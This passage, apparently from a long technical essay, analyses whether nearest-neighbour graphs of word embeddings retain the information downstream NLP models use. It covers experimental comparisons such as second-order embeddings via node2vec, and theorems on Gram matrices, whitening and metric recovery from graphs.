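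The paraphrase scores are no evidence either way. According to *ABCNN* (2015), 1,147 of the 1,725 test pairs are true paraphrases. A program that always answers "paraphrase" therefore has a precision of 66.5 per cent and a recall of 100 per cent, for an F1 of 79.9. *A Survey of Paraphrasing and Textual Entailment Methods* (2009) lists this baseline. The original vectors scored 79.8 and the second-order vectors 79.4, so neither did better than the baseline.

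Accuracy is a little more informative here than F1, and it can be calculated from the published precision and recall. It is about 68.5 per cent for the original vectors, 67.5 for the second-order ones and 66.5 for the constant answer. The neighbour graph therefore keeps about half of the original vectors' two-point gain over the constant answer, but a one-point difference is only 17 test pairs and could easily be due to chance.

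The fault lies in the classifier, since the survey lists systems that reach an accuracy of 76 per cent on the same pairs. Newman-Griffis and Fosler-Lussier represented each sentence by the sum of its word vectors, s₁ for the first sentence and s₂ for the second, and placed the two sums side by side. They then trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier that gives each coordinate a weight and answers "paraphrase" if

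w₁·s₁ + w₂·s₂ + b > 0

Here w₁ and w₂ are the learned weights and b is a constant. The first term depends only on the first sentence and the second term only on the second sentence, so this classifier can't detect that two sentences are alike, however good the word vectors are.

They also tried the difference s₁ − s₂ as input. Swapping the two sentences reverses this input's effect on the score, although it doesn't change whether they are paraphrases. F1 was 58.2 with the original vectors and 57.2 with the second-order ones, compared with about 57.1 for tossing a coin for each pair.

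*Convolutional Neural Network Architectures for Matching Natural Language Sentences* (2015) also reports that a baseline built from word embeddings reached 68.7 per cent accuracy on these pairs, close to the 68.5 per cent calculated above.

**Inference between sentences.** SNLI's three labels are about equally common, so guessing would be right about a third of the time, and both kinds of vectors do far better than that. A more useful baseline would be the same network started with random vectors, since it can learn a good deal about common words from the 550,152 training pairs. Its accuracy is unknown, so we can't tell what share of the benefit the neighbour graph preserved.

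For the entity tagger, approximate baselines come from other papers. Lample and colleagues' tagger had an F1 of 90.94 with pretrained word vectors and 83.63 without them. If 83.63 was also the baseline in the 2017 study, the original vectors added 3.93 points and the second-order vectors added 3.03, or 77 per cent as much. If the baseline was instead 80.76, the F1 for random vectors in the other tagging paper, the gains were 6.80 and 5.90 points, so the second-order vectors added 87 per cent as much.

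Both estimates are rough because the set-ups differed. Lample and colleagues used a variant of skip-gram that accounts for word order, and their full system scored more than three points higher than the same tagger did with the 2017 study's original vectors. If the true baseline in the 2017 study was higher than either borrowed figure, the neighbour graph preserved a smaller share of the vectors' contribution than estimated. Still, the evidence suggests that the graph preserved most of that contribution, so of the three tasks, named entity recognition best supports the 2017 hypothesis.

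The gap between original and second-order vectors is also small compared with the gap between different sets of original vectors. In *End-to-end Sequence Labeling via Bi-directional LSTM-CNNs-CRF*, the tagger scored 84.91 with Google's word2vec vectors and 91.21 with GloVe. This 6.3-point difference is seven times the 0.9 points that Newman-Griffis and Fosler-Lussier lost when they replaced the original vectors with second-order ones. The paper suggests that the word2vec vectors did worse partly because they lack many punctuation marks and numbers.

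### What else the entity tagger had to work with

The tagger uses word vectors but also processes the letters of each word with a second, smaller LSTM, which Newman-Griffis and Fosler-Lussier kept. A capital letter or a typical ending can reveal a name even if the word's vector is useless. The score of 86.66 therefore reflects both neighbour relations and spelling.

When Lample and colleagues removed the letters from their full system, F1 fell by only 0.74, to 90.20. This small drop may understate how much information the letters contain, because some of it may also be in the word vectors. For example, a capital letter and a word's usual contexts can both mark it as a name. If they do overlap, the letters may have made up for some of what the second-order vectors had lost. Running the tagger on second-order vectors without the letters would have been a harder test.

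The tagger also adjusts the word vectors while it trains, so the second-order embeddings provided only their starting values. By the end of training, the vectors of words in the training articles no longer came from the graph alone.

Words that never appear in the training articles keep their initial vectors. Of the 5,648 names in the test articles, 1,597 (28 per cent) contain a word that is missing from the training articles but has a GloVe vector. Pretrained vectors may help most with these names, and this may explain why a neighbour graph works so well. If a surname is missing from the training articles but most of its neighbours are surnames that appear there, node2vec will place it among them, and the tagger can treat it the same way. The tagger doesn't need the exact distances between the surnames to do this.

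### Different mistakes behind similar totals

The totals conceal larger changes in the four kinds of names.

| Kind of name | Precision: original | Precision: second-order | Recall: original | Recall: second-order | F1: original | F1: second-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persons | 94.0 | 88.5 | 89.6 | 91.3 | 91.8 | 89.9 |
| Locations | 92.3 | 89.8 | 91.1 | 91.9 | 91.7 | 90.8 |
| Organisations | 86.4 | 85.4 | 85.2 | 82.0 | 85.8 | 83.7 |
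| Miscellaneous | 68.7 | 74.4 | 79.0 | 78.3 | 73.5 | 76.3 |

Precision fell by 5.5 points for persons and rose by 5.7 for miscellaneous names. The test set contains 1,617 persons, so these percentages imply that wrong "person" labels about doubled, from roughly 92 to 192. Wrong "miscellaneous" labels fell from roughly 253 to 189. With the three-run graph, precision on miscellaneous names rose further, to 77.1.

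Newman-Griffis and Fosler-Lussier explain this by saying that second-order embeddings cope better with varied material and are less specific. Miscellaneous names are a mixed group by definition, while persons appear in more uniform ways. The results fit this explanation, but a simpler one is that the second tagger may just have set the boundary between the categories differently. It applied the label "person" about 127 more times and "miscellaneous" about 68 fewer times. Retraining the tagger several times would show whether the shift is stable, but the tables give only one score per setting and no measure of variation.

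Rare names could be another cause. A word that occurs only a few times often has more or less arbitrary neighbours, as *cibber* does. In the original space, low cosines show that these neighbours are distant, but the unweighted graph leaves out that information.

A tagger given only neighbour relations can reach nearly the same F1 as one given the vectors, yet make different mistakes. The neighbour graph may therefore be enough to achieve that score but still lack some of the information that the other tagger uses from the vectors.

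### A comparison of encodings

Whitaker and colleagues added the missing random vectors and a range of intermediate steps. They started from three widely used sets of vectors with 300 coordinates: word2vec trained on Google News, GloVe trained on web pages, and FastText, which extends word2vec to use parts of words. They transformed each set in several ways, each meant to remove certain geometric properties, and ran every version through the same tests.

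The mildest changes were affine transformations, which move, rotate, reflect or scale the whole space. One of them, a homothety, scales the space around a point other than the origin.

The next encoding replaced each vector with its cosine distances (one minus the cosine) to the 10,000 most frequent words. Since 10,000 numbers are too many for the downstream models, Whitaker and colleagues compressed them to 300 with an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to pass its input through a narrow layer and then reconstruct it. The numbers in the narrow layer became the new vector.

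The third group used neighbour graphs and node2vec, as in 2017, but with five neighbours instead of ten. One version gave all links the same weight, and another weighted each link by the cosine between the two words' vectors. A third version, the thresholded graph, also linked every pair of words with a cosine of at least 0.05. Whitaker and colleagues couldn't run this version on the word2vec vectors because the vocabulary was too large.

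Finally, the random encoding gave every word a meaningless vector.

Ten of the tests were intrinsic. Six compared cosines with human similarity ratings, and four checked whether words of the same category cluster together. The other five were downstream tasks: classifying the relation between two nouns, judging whether a sentence from a film review is positive, judging whether a whole review is positive, telling subjective from objective sentences, and natural language inference on SNLI. Most of the downstream models were neural networks, but the subjectivity classifier was logistic regression on summed word vectors.

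| Encoding | What it keeps before any conversion | Conversion to 300 coordinates | Effect on downstream tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation, reflection, enlargement | All cosines | None needed | Harmless |
| Moving the whole space | All straight-line distances | None needed | Slight |
| Homothety | All ratios of straight-line distances | None needed | Noticeable drop |
| Distances to 10,000 words | All cosines | Autoencoder | Largest drop |
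| Thresholded graph | Cosines of 0.05 or more, and five neighbours | node2vec | Mean score about 0.65 to 0.66 |
| Five-neighbour graphs | Five neighbours, with or without cosines | node2vec | Mean score about 0.72 to 0.74 |

Whitaker and colleagues plotted the scores of the original and random vectors and put the exact figures in tables in an online repository. They wrote that the neighbour encodings recover most of the downstream performance that the cosine-distance encoding had lost, and in their conference slides they called the two groups "on par with affines". From this they concluded that downstream models depend mainly on local similarity.

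On the intrinsic tests, by contrast, the neighbour encodings averaged only about 0.32 to 0.44, far below the affine ones. These tests use only the relative positions of words, but relative position covers much more than a short list of neighbours. To match the human ratings, an embedding has to place moderately similar pairs, such as *plane* and *car*, between the very similar pairs and the unrelated ones. Most moderately similar words are not on each other's lists of five, so the order has to come from whatever node2vec reconstructs, and the 2017 study had already shown how strongly node2vec can compress the differences between cosines. Short neighbour lists converted in this way are therefore a poor basis for graded similarity, even where they work well for classifying text.

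### Why a fuller description scored worse

The cosine-distance encoding did worse than the neighbour graphs, which is puzzling because it was meant to keep more information. It keeps nearly all the information, at least before the autoencoder compresses the encoding.

Let u be a word's vector after scaling to length 1. Write the scaled vectors of the 10,000 reference words as the rows of a matrix R. The cosines between the word and the reference words are then

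y = Ru

This is a system of 10,000 equations with only 300 unknowns, the coordinates of u. If at least 300 of the reference vectors point in independent directions, as one would expect of 10,000 different words, the system has exactly one solution:

u = (RᵀR)⁻¹Rᵀy

Suppose, for example, that embeddings have two coordinates, the reference vectors are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and a word's cosines with them are 0.8 and 0.96. The first cosine is the first coordinate of the word's unit vector u, so u₁ = 0.8. The second gives 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × u₂ = 0.96, so u₂ = 0.6. The two cosines therefore determine the word's direction, (0.8, 0.6).

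The 10,000 distances therefore determine the direction of every vector and lose only its length. The directions are enough to compute all the cosines and every neighbour list, so a list of five neighbours adds no information about the cosines. The poor score must come largely from the conversion, unless the downstream tasks depended heavily on vector length. However, the neighbour graphs also dropped the lengths, and they did better.

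Whitaker and colleagues recognised part of this problem, warning that the autoencoder was likely to add noise and that its effects needed further investigation. Their other explanation was that comparing a word with thousands of others brings in semantic noise from irrelevant words. But such noise is not inherent in the distances, because all 10,000 of them depend linearly on 300 numbers and a linear compression could have stored them in 300 coordinates without loss. The autoencoder instead used a non-linear function that replaces negative values with zero, and trained for 50 rounds to reduce the squared error over all the distances. That target gives no special weight to the few words closest to the one being encoded, so even a small average error could change which words appear nearest.

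The thresholded graph leads to the same conclusion without any algebra. It includes the five nearest neighbours of every word and weights its links by cosine, so keeping the five heaviest links from each word recovers the five-neighbour graph. Although the thresholded graph therefore contains strictly more information, its mean downstream score was at least six points lower on a scale of 100. Whitaker and colleagues traced this to rare words, such as *Chanterelle* in FastText and *demangler* in GloVe, which had the most links and were mainly linked to one another. Random walks that enter such a cluster tend to stay there, and node2vec then learns mostly from rare words. The extra links therefore made the graph harder for node2vec to use.

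A score can fall without any loss of information, even without a conversion. Performance dropped on all tasks after a homothety, although a homothety preserves the order of all straight-line distances and a network could undo it with its first layer. Whitaker and colleagues suggested that networks train better when the values of each coordinate average about zero. They also found that moving the whole space, which changes the cosines too, did the downstream models little harm, so the altered cosines alone are unlikely to explain the drop.

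These results limit what the comparison can show. Node2vec received only the graph, so whatever raised the neighbour encodings' score above that of random vectors was in the graph. A low score for the cosine-distance encoding is harder to interpret, because the encoding may lack something the task needs or the autoencoder may have obscured it. The comparison can therefore still support the claim that a neighbour graph is sufficient for much of the performance, but not the claim that local similarity matters more than global distances, because that claim depends on comparing encodings that went through different converters.

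A fairer comparison would keep the converter fixed and change only the information that goes into it. One could give node2vec the true neighbour lists, lists of words at an intermediate distance, and randomly rewired lists with the same number of links. The rewired lists would show how well node2vec vectors do when the links are random. Applying a lossless linear compression to the cosine distances would show how much of the drop the autoencoder caused.

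Whitaker and colleagues concluded from their results that methods for training embeddings should concentrate on local structure. They pointed to a 2018 method that improved word2vec embeddings by favouring noise words currently close to the target instead of drawing them by frequency. That fits their conclusion, but changing the noise words alters the whole space along with the neighbourhoods, so the improvement can't be credited to the neighbour lists alone.

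### How local a neighbour graph is

Another reason to doubt that these experiments isolate local similarity is that node2vec follows chains of links, which can connect words far apart even though each list covers only a word's nearest neighbours.

If twelve words are arranged in a ring and each word's list contains only the two words beside it, no list includes words four places apart. A random walk of four steps can still get that far. It ends where it began with probability 6/16, two places away on a given side with probability 4/16, and four places away on a given side with probability 1/16. Words therefore occur together less often the farther apart they are on the ring, so the walks give skip-gram graded information about distance that appears in none of the lists.

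Real neighbour graphs have many more paths. With ten links per word, three steps can reach up to 1,000 different words, though overlapping lists reduce that number. Node2vec can therefore group the names of towns in one large region and verbs in another, even if most towns are not on each other's lists. Under certain conditions, a neighbour graph determines the distances between all its points up to a common scale.

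A downstream model trained on second-order embeddings might depend entirely on such regions. For instance, knowing roughly which part of the vocabulary the words come from may be enough to decide whether a sentence is subjective. If so, the neighbour graph would be enough for the task because the broad layout of the space can be recovered from it, and the exact neighbours of each word would matter little. Neither study's results distinguish this possibility from real dependence on close neighbours. One way to test it would be to swap words at random within each region and retrain the model, since the swaps destroy the short neighbour lists but preserve the layout.

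The 2017 and 2019 results also depend on a fixed vocabulary. Whitaker and colleagues recommended attention to local structure in contextual embeddings too, such as those from ELMo and BERT, which give a word a new vector in every sentence. But node2vec learns one vector for each node in the graph when it runs. For a contextual model, every occurrence of a word would need its own node, and each new sentence would bring occurrences that have none. An experimenter could run the model on the new sentence, find the stored occurrences nearest to each resulting vector and combine their second-order vectors. However, the full model's vectors would then determine the neighbours, so the neighbour lists would already reflect its processing of the context.

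## Mathematical results on what a trained model can see in its inputs

The 2017 and 2019 experiments used a program to turn a neighbour graph back into vectors, so they could not separate the information in the graph from the program's performance. Proofs avoid this problem but rely on assumptions that real systems may not meet. For a broad class of networks, training depends on the input vectors only through their inner products. Linear regression depends on even less, and its predictions can stay the same when the neighbours change. However, a neighbour graph with enough links determines the distances between all its points.

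### Gradient descent and the Gram matrix

*Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable* (Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues, 2021) studies networks with a dense first layer, where every input coordinate feeds into every unit. The layer multiplies an input vector x by a weight matrix W, and the rest of the network, which may have any form, receives only the product z = Wx. The starting weights are random and isotropic, so any rotated or reflected copy of them is equally likely.

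Gradient descent trains the network by repeatedly changing the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss with respect to zᵢ, the first-layer output for training input xᵢ. One step changes the weights by

W ← W − η Σ gᵢxᵢᵀ

where η is the step size and the sum runs over the training inputs. Multiplying both sides by xⱼ, the vector of any word j, gives the effect of the step on that word:

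zⱼ ← zⱼ − η Σ gᵢ(xᵢ·xⱼ)

The input vectors now appear only in inner products. This holds for test words as well as training words.

The rest of the proof goes step by step through training. Suppose two embedding spaces have the same Gram matrix, and at some step they give the same first-layer outputs and later-layer weights. Then the gradients are also the same, so the next step changes these outputs and weights in the same way. Two spaces with the same Gram matrix and the same number of coordinates differ only by a rotation or reflection. Because the random initial weights favour no orientation, the initial outputs have the same probability distribution in both spaces. The test predictions therefore also have the same distribution at every later step.

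Wadia and colleagues concluded that test predictions depend on the inputs only through the Gram matrix of the training and test inputs together. The predictions also depend on the labels and the random initialization. Two runs from the same random seed will usually differ if one uses rotated vectors, but neither orientation has an advantage across many seeds.

If the network takes one training step on p alone, with gradient g, its first-layer output for the three invented words changes by −2ηg for p, −1.3ηg for q and −1.2ηg for r. These changes are proportional to each word's inner product with p, so rotating the plane does not affect them.

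Absolute coordinates are therefore dispensable for such a network, but the theorem allows one to discard very little. Wadia and colleagues counted how many numbers determine the Gram matrix of n vectors with d coordinates, where n is much larger than d:

nd − d(d − 1)/2

Zhou and colleagues' comparison uses 25,097 words with 300 coordinates each, so the vectors contain 7,529,100 numbers. Specifying their Gram matrix takes 7,484,250, or 0.6 per cent fewer. Replacing the vectors with neighbour lists discards far more, and the theorem does not show that downstream models can do without the discarded information.

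### Near and far pairs

In the example, r is not on p's one-word neighbour list, yet r's output moves 92 per cent as far as q's. The update formula gives more weight to similar words, since a larger inner product means a larger change. But that weight declines gradually, and a strongly negative inner product changes the output as much as a strongly positive one.

Distant words can also matter because there are so many of them. Suppose a word has ten neighbours at a cosine of 0.7 and 25,086 other words at an average cosine of 0.05, all with vectors of length 1. If every word had the same gradient, the ten neighbours would contribute 7 units to the update and the others about 1,254. Real gradients have different signs and partly cancel, to a degree that depends on the task. The theorem therefore does not establish whether local similarity dominates, and experiments are needed to find out.

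The theorem does fit two of Whitaker and colleagues' results. Rotations preserve the Gram matrix, and they did not lower the scores. Homotheties did lower the scores. They change the points' positions relative to the origin, and therefore the inner products, so the theorem gives no reason to expect equal scores.

### The assumptions

Requiring a dense first layer is not very restrictive for models that use word vectors. An LSTM multiplies every word vector it reads by the same weights, and each update to those weights is a sum of multiples of word vectors, so the argument applies to LSTMs too. It also holds when training adjusts the word vectors themselves, as in the entity tagger of the 2017 study, because rotating the vectors also rotates their updates.

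Isotropy holds exactly if each starting weight is drawn independently from the same normal distribution centred on zero. It fails if the weights are drawn from a fixed interval, because the possible sets of weights then fill a cube, which is not the same in every direction. Wadia and colleagues also tested an image network that met neither the density nor the isotropy condition, and a consequence of the theorem still held approximately.

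The proof also depends on the optimiser. It covers plain gradient descent and its stochastic version, which uses a few examples at a time, but not Adam, a widely used optimiser that scales the step for each weight separately. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) proves that a rotation can affect Adam's results. In one test in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026), a rotation changed the matrix that Adam fitted by about a third of its size.

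### What linear regression ignores

A model may depend on much less than the whole Gram matrix. Let X be a table with one word vector per row, and y a list with one target number per word, say a pleasantness rating. Least-squares regression chooses the weights w that minimise the total squared error of the predictions Xw. As Leszczynski, May and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Downstream Instability of Word Embeddings*, note, its predictions for the training words are

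Xw = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy = UUᵀy

The columns of U, the left singular vectors of X, are perpendicular, have length 1 and span the same space as the columns of X. Multiplying y by UUᵀ gives the list of predictions closest to y that any choice of weights can produce.

Multiplying every word vector by the same invertible matrix A turns the table X into XA. The coordinates change, but the weights A⁻¹w now give the same predictions that w gave before, since XA·A⁻¹w = Xw. The model can therefore produce exactly the same lists of predictions as before, so UUᵀ is unchanged. The trained model's predictions are also unchanged, including those for words outside the training set. *On the Downstream Performance of Compressed Word Embeddings* (2019) makes the same point about linear models in general. If two embedding tables have the same left singular vectors, then for any linear model on one, there is a linear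 model on the other that makes the same predictions.

The matrix A may be a rotation, but it may also stretch the space, and stretching can reorder neighbours. Multiplying the second coordinate of each of the three words by 3 has this effect:

| | Original space | Second axis stretched by 3 |
|---|---|---|
| p | (1, 1) | (1, 3) |
| q | (1, 0.3) | (1, 0.9) |
| r | (0.2, 1) | (0.2, 3) |
| Cosine of p and q | 0.88 | 0.87 |
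| Cosine of p and r | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Nearest neighbour of p | q | r |
| Weights of a linear model | (2, 3) | (2, 1) |
| Its predictions for p, q and r | 5, 2.9, 3.4 | 5, 2.9, 3.4 |

The model compensates by dividing its second weight by 3. A neural network with a dense first layer can do the same by multiplying its first-layer weights by the inverse of A, as Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. The network can still compute every function from the stretched vectors that it could compute from the original ones.

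An extreme case is whitening, a linear map that gives the data the same spread in every direction. The Gram matrix of the whitened words is UUᵀ. If there are no more words than coordinates and no word's vector is a linear combination of the others, UUᵀ is the identity matrix. All pairs of words are then at right angles, so no word has a nearest neighbour, but least-squares regression still reproduces every training target.

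Whitening leaves a good deal of structure when there are more words (n) than coordinates (d). Wadia and colleagues calculate that (n − d)d numbers are enough to describe a whitened space, or 7,439,100 for the 25,097 words. The original Gram matrix needs only 45,150 more. These are the overall scale and the 45,149 ways to change the cosines that Carrington and colleagues counted. Changing a small share of the numbers is therefore enough to rearrange the neighbours.

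Nearest neighbours in an embedding space may not be close in meaning, because the training method may have set the cosines between embeddings for unrelated reasons. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, analysed linear models with a penalty on large weights. They found that the cosines are not unique in some of these models and depend on the form of the penalty in others. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) replies that the problem comes from a mismatch between the training objective and the measure, and that forcing all vectors to length 1 during training removes the freedom to rescale single axes. This fixes the problem for new embeddings, but not for vectors trained without the constraint and normalised afterwards.

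The ambiguity also exists in newer models. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) studies a class of models that includes GPT-2 and GPT-3. It proves that, if the data are varied enough, two models in this class with the same output probabilities can have different internal vectors, but these are always related by an invertible linear map.

### One map and two ways of comparing sentences

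Artetxe, Labaka and colleagues (2018), in *Uncovering divergent linguistic information in word embeddings*, measured how such a map affects a system that relies on cosines and one that learns from examples. They computed the perpendicular directions along which the word vectors are most and least spread out, and multiplied the coordinate along each direction by λ^α, where λ is the sum of the squared coordinates along that direction and α is a number the experimenter chooses.

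With α = 0, the map is only a rotation. With α = 0.5, it stretches the directions that are already long, and the more similar two words' original inner products with all the other words are, the more similar the two words count as being. With α = −0.5, it whitens the space. All these maps are invertible, so none removes information.

The task was to rate how similar two sentences are in meaning, and the score was the correlation with human ratings, multiplied by 100. The simpler system left out very common words, averaged the remaining word vectors of each sentence and took the cosine of the two averages. The other system, the Decomposable Attention Model, is a neural network that compares the words of one sentence with those of the other. It learned the task from examples and used the word vectors as fixed inputs.

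| GloVe vectors | Cosine of averages | Trained attention model |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.54 | 74.89 |
| α = 0.5 | 46.35 | 71.20 |
| Best α | 68.96 (α = −0.5) | 76.36 (α = −0.7) |

Setting α to 0.5 lowered the cosine method's score by 18.19 points and the trained attention model's by 3.69. Artetxe and colleagues explain the difference by the algebra above. The attention model first applies its own linear map to the word vectors, so changing α does not affect its best possible solution. They suggest that the remaining variation comes from regularisation, the normalisation of vector lengths and the difficulty of finding the optimum.

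The same kind of map also undermined a comparison between embeddings. On SimLex-999, a set of human similarity ratings for word pairs, FastText scored 50.48 and GloVe 40.70. With the best α for each, the scores were 51.55 and 51.54. Artetxe and colleagues chose α on the test data, so both adjusted scores are somewhat inflated. Still, maps that a linear downstream model could have learned by itself removed a gap of almost ten points in a cosine-based test. Carrington and colleagues observe that tuning a single exponent explores only one of the many dimensions in which the solution can vary.

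The cosine method was certain to perform worse, because it uses only cosines. The trained model's performance fell about a fifth as much, which shows that most of the information this model used was still available after a large change in similarity, but also that the original geometry was of some use.

### Why stretching still affects training

Stretching the space changes the Gram matrix but not the predictions of least-squares regression. This is consistent with Wadia and colleagues' theorem that training depends on the Gram matrix. Least-squares regression also depends only on the Gram matrix, which contains both the directions in U and the amount of spread along each of them, but the least-squares solution uses only the directions.

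Gradient descent uses the spread on its way to that solution. In the idealised case of very small steps and starting weights of zero, Wadia and colleagues' formula implies that after training time t the model has covered the share

1 − e^(−λt)

of the way to the final weight along a direction with spread λ. Directions with a large spread therefore come first. Suppose that two directions both have λ = 1. At t = 0.2 the model has covered 18 per cent of the way along each. If someone stretches the second axis by 3, its λ rises to 9, and at the same moment the model has covered 83 per cent of the way along it. At t = 5 the shares are more than 99 per cent in both cases, and the predictions have almost stopped depending on the stretch.

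In practice, people usually stop training when the error on a separate validation set stops falling, which often happens before the slow directions have converged. Stretching the inputs then changes the result. Kornblith and colleagues make the same argument and add that input scale also matters, even if training runs to the end, when a model has more parameters than it needs to fit the data. Many solutions then fit the data perfectly, and the scale of the inputs affects which one gradient descent reaches.

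A penalty on large weights has a similar effect. If the penalty is μ times the sum of the squared weights, the weight along each direction gets only a fraction λ/(λ + μ) of the way to its unpenalised value, however long the model trains. With μ = 1, that fraction is 50 per cent for λ = 1 and 90 per cent for λ = 9. After stretching, a weight one third as large produces the same predictions, so its penalty is one ninth as large.

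Wadia and colleagues demonstrated the effect by training linear models and three-layer networks on whitened images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. When they whitened the training and test images together and had fewer images than dimensions, the models did no better than chance on new images. With more data the models recovered only gradually, and at the largest size tested there was still a gap of 20 per cent between three-layer networks trained on whitened and unwhitened images. Whitening also made training faster. The experiment used images rather than word vectors, and the theory predicts little harm when inputs vastly outnumber dimensions, as the words of a large vocabulary do. In Artetxe and colleagues' experiment, negative values of α, which include whitening, barely affected the trained model.

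Early stopping may also explain why neighbours often indicate what a model learns. According to Kornblith and colleagues, the distances between examples depend mainly on the directions in which the examples are most spread out, and gradient descent learns along those directions first. A property that varies along them will tend to be shared by neighbours and easy to learn.

For other properties, nearest neighbours can predict poorly. For example, suppose four words have embeddings (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1), and a property depends only on the sign of the second coordinate. Each word's nearest neighbour has the opposite sign, so copying its label always gives the wrong answer, even though a linear model with weights (0, 1) classifies all four words correctly. Gradient descent would learn the second direction slowly, because its λ is a hundredth of the first direction's, but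 would find it with enough training.

### From a neighbour graph back to distances

Stretching can change the neighbours without changing the predictions, but a whole graph of neighbour lists contains much more information about the vectors than any single list. Hashimoto, Sun and Jaakkola (2014) proved in *Metric recovery from directed unweighted graphs* that a neighbour graph with enough links determines the distances between all its points, up to a common scale. Their method needs only the graph and the number of dimensions.

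The difficulty is that every word has the same number of links, so a word's own links do not show whether its neighbours are close or distant. Hashimoto and colleagues solved this with a random walk:

1. Let a walker follow randomly chosen links for a long time, and record how often it visits each word. At any point, more of the neighbours lie on the side where points are denser, so the walker drifts towards dense regions.
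2. Convert the visits into distances. In a graph of k nearest neighbours in d dimensions, the distance from a word to its k-th neighbour is proportional, in the limit, to π^(−1/(d+2)), where π is the share of visits to that word.
3. Give each link the length estimated for the word where it starts.
4. Add up the lengths along the shortest path between two words to estimate the distance between them.

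The correction in the second and third steps is necessary because counting links alone distorts distances. *On the Estimation of Latent Distances Using Graph Distances* (2018) compares the edge of the point cloud to a "freeway". Points near the edge have neighbours that are farther away, so each link in a path along the edge covers a greater distance.

This method measures distance along paths inside the region that the points fill. This equals the straight-line distance if the region has no holes or bends that force a detour. Node2vec also learns from random walks, but it does not estimate these distances. A graph may therefore determine the distances even if its node2vec vectors do not reproduce them.

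### Why the theorem does not certify ten neighbours

The proof requires the number of links per word, k, to grow faster than

n^(2/(d+2)) · (log n)^(d/(d+2))

where n is the number of words and log is the natural logarithm. For a million words in 100 dimensions, the first factor is about 1.3 and the second about 13.1, so the product is about 17. The 2017 study used ten links per word, and the 2019 study five.

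The condition concerns an endless sequence of ever larger graphs, in which k divided by this expression must grow without limit. Multiplying the 17 by a constant would not change the theorem, and the theorem guarantees no particular accuracy for any single graph. The condition therefore does not show that ten links are slightly too few or that twenty would be enough.

The proof also requires the neighbourhoods to shrink to zero size as the number of words grows, which happens very slowly in high dimensions. If n points are spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball, the k nearest neighbours of the point at the centre lie within a distance of about (k/n)^(1/d) times the ball's radius.

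| Dimensions | Value of the expression for a million points | Distance to the tenth neighbour, as a share of the ball's radius |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,717 | 0.003 |
| 10 | 89 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 17 | 0.89 |

The small value for 100 dimensions is misleading because, as the table shows, even the ten nearest of a million points are typically almost as far away as the edge of the ball. These neighbourhoods are therefore not local in the sense the proof requires. Bringing the tenth neighbour within a tenth of the radius would take 10¹⁰¹ points. Real word vectors are less evenly spread and may lie close to a surface of much lower dimension, which would make their neighbourhoods tighter. But the expression is larger in lower dimensions, and for ten dimensions it is already far above ten links.

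A real vocabulary may also fail to meet the theorem's other conditions. The proof assumes that the points are independent draws from a smooth distribution, and it relies on a continuity condition that Hashimoto and colleagues have conjectured but not proved in general. A graph with too few links may also split into separate pieces, and it then doesn't determine the distances between them. Hashimoto and colleagues say that avoiding this takes on the order of log n links, which is 13.8 for a million words, again before multiplying by an unknown constant.

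In simulations with graphs of 100 to 20,000 points, the random walk estimated the points' density almost perfectly even when k stayed at 50. In high dimensions, the estimates varied too little between dense and sparse regions unless there were many points, though they still ranked those regions well. For 2,000 images of handwritten digits, distances estimated from the graph matched the true distances closely at short range and broadly at long range. The theorem's condition on k is therefore probably stricter than necessary, but these results do not show that ten links per word are enough for a large vocabulary.

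The formula in the second step suggests a further difficulty, because the method must recover very small differences in distance. In 100 dimensions, a word that the walker visits ten times as often as another has a neighbourhood radius only 2 per cent smaller. Many of these differences do add up along a path, however.

### Rankings of distances

Ordinal embedding, which goes back to work by Roger Shepard and Joseph Kruskal in the 1960s, is the related problem of reconstructing points from comparisons alone, such as "*frog* is closer to *toad* than to *pie*". A neighbour list is an incomplete set of such comparisons.

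Arias-Castro (2015), in *Some Theory for Ordinal Embedding*, proved that if every point comes with a full ranking of all the others by distance, the rankings determine the whole arrangement, except for its position, orientation and scale, as the points fill a region ever more densely. Coda and Arias-Castro (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Spherical Multidimensional Scaling*, proved the corresponding result for cosine similarity between vectors of length 1, the measure normally used for neighbour lists of words. In that case, only a rotation or reflection is left undetermined.

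The points in any finite set can still move slightly without changing the order of their pairwise similarities. In the three-word example, moving q from (1, 0.3) to (1, 0.35) changes its cosines with the other two words but not the order of the three pairs. More points leave less room for such moves. When comparisons between all pairs are available, Arias-Castro's bound on the remaining error is proportional to the largest gap the points leave in the region. In high dimensions, such gaps stay wide for any realistic number of points. He notes that his results treat the dimension as fixed and implicitly small.

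Ellenberg and Jain (2019), in *Convergence rates for ordinal embedding*, separate this question of accuracy from the question of how many comparisons are needed to infer the rest. For a related kind of graph, *Denoising Distances in Metric Measure Spaces* (2026) describes algorithms whose error shrinks as n^(−c/d), where n is the number of points, d is the dimension and c is some constant. If c were 1, halving the error in 100 dimensions would take 2¹⁰⁰ times as many points.

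Points are harder to reconstruct from neighbour graphs than from full rankings. Yoshikazu Terada and Ulrike von Luxburg argued in 2014 that a number of links of the same order as in Hashimoto and colleagues' condition is enough, but Arias-Castro warned that their argument rests on an apparently incomplete proof. He could prove reconstruction only for much larger neighbourhoods, with the number of neighbours k well above √(n log n), and he also assumed comparisons among the neighbours. For a million words, that means well above 3,700 neighbours per word.

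### Neighbours as a description of the geometry

For vectors of length 1, distances and inner products carry the same information, since

xᵢ·xⱼ = 1 − |xᵢ − xⱼ|²/2

If a neighbour graph has enough links to determine the distances between such vectors, it also determines their Gram matrix, and with it everything that gradient descent can use under Wadia and colleagues' assumptions. In the other direction, anyone who has the Gram matrix can read off every neighbour list. (For vectors of unequal length, one also needs to know where the origin lies.)

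Nearest neighbours therefore carry some of the same information as the geometry of the embedding space. A downstream model that scores well on second-order embeddings may be using broad directions that the neighbour graph preserves, so its score is not evidence that directions are unimportant. No theorem yet establishes how much of the geometry a graph with five or ten links per word preserves for a vocabulary of realistic size.

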